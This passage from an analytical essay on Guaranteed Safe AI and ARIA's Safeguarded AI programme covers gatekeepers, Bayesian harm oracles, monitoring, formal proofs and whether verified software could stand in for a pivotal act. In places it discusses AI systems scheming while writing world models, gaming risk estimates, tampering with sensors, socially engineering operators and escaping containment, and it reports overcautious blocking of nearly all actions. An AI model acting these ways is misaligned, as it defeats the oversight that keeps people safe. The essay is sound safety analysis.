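The gatekeeper must then pass enough plans to be useful, and a certificate does not ensure that it will. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies software that blocks an AI agent's risky actions while the agent runs. The paper notes that one kind of statistical safety certificate may be achievable only by blocking every action.

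Franco and Gershenson also point out that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. They cite an experiment in which combined language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for isolated models. The same could happen with world models. Suppose two towns each prove that their plant can safely draw water from a river, each using a model in which the other town's use stays the same. The two plants together may run the river dry.

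### Letting the data set the level of caution

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use observations to decide which models to take into account. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If all the members are equally credible, the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm, but the committee can give less weight to theories that fit the data badly.

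Formally, each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The method keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every more probable theory. It allows an action only if the probability of harm is below a limit under every theory that it keeps. Write P(true) for the prior weight of the correct theory. If

α < δ × P(true),

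then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never drops the correct theory, so its highest estimate of harm is never below the true probability.

For example, if the correct theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and people want 99% confidence, α must be below 10⁻⁵. If it started at one in a billion, α must be below 10⁻¹¹, and the method may also keep many strange theories. If the correct theory was never on the list, its weight is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues openly state their assumption that it is on the list. This is an easier version of the accuracy problem, because people only have to include the correct theory among the candidates, not identify it.

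Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a single reward is too large, so the most profitable levers tend to be the most dangerous. The method considered 1,024 theories of how the levers pay, and the correct one was always among them. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls. With α close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like simple averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

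In this game even a 90% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001, presumably near the values at which the method rejects almost everything. This is discouraging because the list included the true hypothesis. But this is a single toy problem, and Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their unsolved problems, along with how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

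### When an AI writes the model

Ammann, like Dalrymple, would have AI assistants help write the world model. She opposes fully automating the work because people would then be exposed to the assistants' mistakes or deliberate scheming.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to remove the scheming. The system estimates the probability that statements about the world are true, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. The training data also separate facts from claims. For example, "The manufacturer says this disinfectant is safe" counts as evidence about what the manufacturer said, and the system has to infer from it whether the disinfectant is safe.

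The 2026 paper's safety theorem covers a predictor whose harm estimates are used by a guardrail to block harmful outputs. A catastrophic output would get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that few possible predictors do this and that nothing in the training favours them. Under assumptions to that effect, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

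If the assumptions hold, people would have much less reason to fear that the AI had deliberately left a chemical reaction out of the model. The AI could still make an honest mistake. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, and the 2026 paper excludes harms that result from too little data or computing power. The paper therefore mainly addresses deception, and leaves open whether the available data reveal every hazard that matters. It also sets out requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a finished algorithm.

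### Monitoring and backup

Errors that remain in the model may show up while the system runs, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the backup controller take over whenever observations diverge from the model's predictions. Hatfield-Dodds, in his reply to Ammann, likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This objection seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which is what monitoring tests.

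A backup also makes the proof easier. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the plant stays in a condition from which the backup could rescue it. It does not have to show that the main controller is safe indefinitely, so Dickson's objection that guarantees will last only for short periods matters much less.

But a guardrail can preserve safety only while some course of action can still avoid a future failure. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines the situations where this is possible as an AI agent's safe set. The calculation of this set uses the AI's own representation of the world. If that representation omits a hazard, the calculation may show that there is still time to recover when there is none.

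The monitor also depends on its sensors. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, the data cannot distinguish them. If a plan interferes with the sensors, they may never record the harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating tampering itself as harm.

Monitoring could make up for a fairly rough model of a water plant. If the chlorine reading drifts from the prediction, operators can close a valve and flush the pipes before many people fall ill. A pivotal act leaves much less chance to correct mistakes, because it has to be hard to undo to stop other people from building a dangerous AI. Its world model would therefore have to be right about the main dangers before the act began.

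## Whether what can be proved is enough to protect the world

A pivotal act has to work the first time. In his original thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple proposed protecting the world without one, through many smaller systems, each with its own proof. AI working behind gatekeepers would help balance electricity grids, manage supply chains and run clinical trials, and society would gradually become harder for a rogue AI to damage. Meanwhile, AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until the world was defended well enough for them to release it.

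Guaranteed Safe AI directly challenges Yudkowsky's claim that any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to be pivotal. The AI behind a gatekeeper can be very strong, because people rely on the proof and not on the AI's weakness. But a proof only protects people from the system it covers, so Dalrymple needed the agreement to deal with everyone else's AI.

### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

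Dalrymple thought developers could keep to such an agreement if making the world safe enough took less than 15 years and if, in the meantime, the safeguarded systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would.

He based this on a simple game in which two developers each choose a safe path or the mainstream one. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1, losing to such an AI is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to both. He puts the chance of an accident at 50% on the mainstream path and 0.6% on the safe one, and gives a safe developer a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival. If protection takes ten years and the safe systems earn about 17% of the unconstrained value during that time, one developer's payoffs are:

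| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Developer chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If its rival keeps the agreement, a developer should keep it too, because it gets 0.66 by keeping it and 0.51 by breaking it. Breaking it would probably win the race, but half of those wins would end in an accident. Neither developer gains by switching alone, so both keeping the agreement is a Nash equilibrium. Both breaking it is also an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival breaks it gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by keeping it. On these numbers, a developer should keep the agreement only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will.

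The result also depends heavily on what developers believe about accidents. With the other figures unchanged, a developer who puts the mainstream risk below about 34% does better by racing, whatever the rival does. One who puts it above about 93% does better on the safe path, even if the rival races. Yudkowsky's estimate is presumably above 93%, so his problem is with developers more optimistic than he is.

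The two conditions leave little room for error. If the safe systems earn only 5%, the agreement holds for about 14 years by the same formula.

Dalrymple's other assumptions about rivals are generous. He assumes that a developer who loses to a safe rival keeps at least 99% of the value of winning, which is a lot to expect from a competing company or government. There are also more than two developers. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%.

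He hoped that rivals could check the certificates of each other's AI systems, perhaps with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer could then confirm that the system its rival presents is safe, but could not tell whether the rival is running another system elsewhere.

### How ARIA changed the plan

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million, to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It had set aside £18 million for one non-profit to do the machine-learning work, such as adapting frontier models to write world models and search for proofs. It cancelled that strand in November 2025.

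Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He also thought he probably would have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to its open-source tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

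ARIA next changed the applications strand, which was supposed to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that is much safer than offering a general-purpose chatbot. Nine teams had received funding to work on safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish but dropped the planned second phase for physical systems. It explains on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". People who do not want a gatekeeper can therefore do without one. This is very close to Yudkowsky's point about the sponge, that building something safe does not stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

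Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she writes that countries have become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper workflow, and that the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams build and verify something for six weeks, and an independent red team then attacks it for a week. The teams then choose a harder target. The first projects could start in September 2026, and ARIA has not yet reported whether their software survived the attacks.

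The older application projects have produced mostly groundwork. ARIA's programme page features one on drug supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. This is a sensible start, but it is still far from a controller that runs a real supply chain with a proof of safety.

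The change is a serious setback for the original reply to Yudkowsky, because the people running the programme no longer expect the agreement it depended on. It is much weaker evidence about whether a world model can be accurate enough. That remains untested, because ARIA dropped the second phase before anyone had tried to deploy a proved controller in a power grid or a hospital. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning strand because AI was improving faster than he expected, which if anything supports his view that AI will be able to find the proofs. But that progress also left less time to build the models and reach an agreement.

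Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because the help people get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. That dependence is awkward for an approach whose main attraction is that people don't have to trust the AI.

### What AI can now prove

Until recently, the obvious objection to formal proof was the amount of work it took. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. ARIA's call for proposals gives 27 person-years for 9,300 lines.

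That work produced very strong guarantees. The proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires and that it stops programs from changing or learning information without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the kernel, completed this set of proofs for AArch64, a common type of processor, in August 2026. The proofs still depend on a list of assumptions.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in its HACMS programme from 2012 to 2017. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert red teams could not break the flight-control software, including that of a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that a proof can hold up in a real machine under deliberate attack, although the attackers were human.

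AI has now made some kinds of proof much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

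Engineers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude's proofs cover 239 of the entry points used in those tests. For every input under 64 MB, they rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

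These guarantees are much weaker than those for seL4. They do not show that a library works correctly, so a decompression program that silently returned the wrong file would pass. They also apply only to the chosen entry points, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash.

AI can prove stronger properties when someone can state them. Ammann gives the example of zlib, a widely used compression library. Earlier in 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That property fits in one sentence, but most programs do not have such a simple definition of success.

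Mathematics provides the clearest case of people accepting an output they had not managed to produce. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, which took months to verify. Mathematicians then spent years developing the methods for a version that a computer could check in full. Claude completed one in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude's proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

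A person reading fifty lines a minute, eight hours a day, would need about a year and a half to read the formal proof of Fermat's theorem. They don't have to read it, but they do need to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem means and that the checking program is sound.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that people can only check what they can follow. Yudkowsky could accept it without conceding much, since he already excludes domains like logical tic-tac-toe from his claim. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before Claude started, but the checker did not use that knowledge and would have tested a proof of a statement not yet known to be true in the same way.

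### Why software is easier than biology or politics

Software is closer to mathematics than any other kind of engineering, because a program is already a formal object and the processor that runs it follows rules that engineers wrote down. A world model for code can therefore mostly describe something people designed.

ARIA's call for proposals argues that being able to prove how code behaves gives defenders a fundamental advantage. The argument covers only "pure cyber" attacks, in which an attacker sends data to a machine over a network or a similar connection. These attacks work by making code behave in ways its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify all the acceptable behaviour and prove that the code never departs from it, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

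The argument is sound if the proof covers everything the attacker can reach, but at present it usually doesn't. Processor manuals describe the rules in hundreds of pages of prose, some of it ambiguous. A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can add bugs. This is one reason to verify compiled code, as Anthropic did. Chips can also leak secrets through physical effects such as timing.

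Engineers can deal with many of these gaps by extending the proof from the source code to the compiled program and then to the chip's design. They cannot do the same for a cell, because nobody designed it and no manual exists. In politics, people may change their behaviour when they hear about a plan. Success with code is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could prove a new virus harmless or predict how governments would respond to an ultimatum.

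### Whether secure infrastructure could replace a pivotal act

The best argument for resilience is that verified software could keep a rogue AI out of the computers it needs. The AI would probably have to break into computers to copy itself, steal money or take control of a power grid. If those computers ran fully verified software, there would be no bugs for it to find, however intelligent it was. A correct proof about an accurate model would still hold against an attacker clever enough to defeat most other defences.

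This protection can also spread quickly. Ammann points out that hardening one operating system or browser protects thousands of systems that depend on it. She compares the task to the work that kept the millennium bug from causing a disaster. The task does not depend on one irreversible act, and red teams can expose mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI will reduce the risk through many ordinary contributions. Verified containment might also let people use a stronger AI to write the next set of proofs without letting it escape.

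But an AI that cannot break the software can still target the people who use it, for example by persuading a water plant's night operator to hand over a password. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. The other 60–70% depends on methods such as phishing and compromised suppliers. Perfect code would not stop these, and attackers would presumably put more effort into them.

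Installing verified software is also slow. Organisations already have a backlog of known patches, partly because they run old systems that they cannot easily switch off. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes that more advanced AI could help remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to formal verification. A firewall also would not stop an AI from designing a pathogen and paying someone to make it.

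Yudkowsky also objects that, even if every computer were secure, other people could still build an AI that destroys the world. A company could train one on fully verified machines, because every program could run exactly as specified and the trained network could still have goals that nobody wanted. To replace a pivotal act, the defences would have to withstand every AI that anyone built afterwards, even if it attacked by means other than software, and they seem very unlikely to do so.

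Resilience could still provide more time, which may be its main value. In Dalrymple's original plan, developers would have spent that time under an agreement not to release unconstrained AI. Without such an agreement, they are likely to spend much of it building stronger AI, so the same defences would have to hold against a growing threat.

Proof could do more if it made an agreement not to build dangerous AI enforceable. AI systems could design chips and monitoring software that let rival countries confirm what each other's data centres were running. Engineers could specify and check much of this design, since it is hardware and code. If the agreement held, it would stop people from building a dangerous AI, which is the purpose of a pivotal act. This is the most promising answer to the claim that a checkable output must be too weak to matter.

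The agreement would need more than proofs, though. Inspectors would have to find undeclared data centres and make sure nobody had tampered with the chips. Ammann's thesis also leaves open Dickson's question of how anyone would know that a proof matches the machine. Governments would also have to want the agreement enough to enforce it, and Ammann's doubts about reaching consensus in time apply here too.
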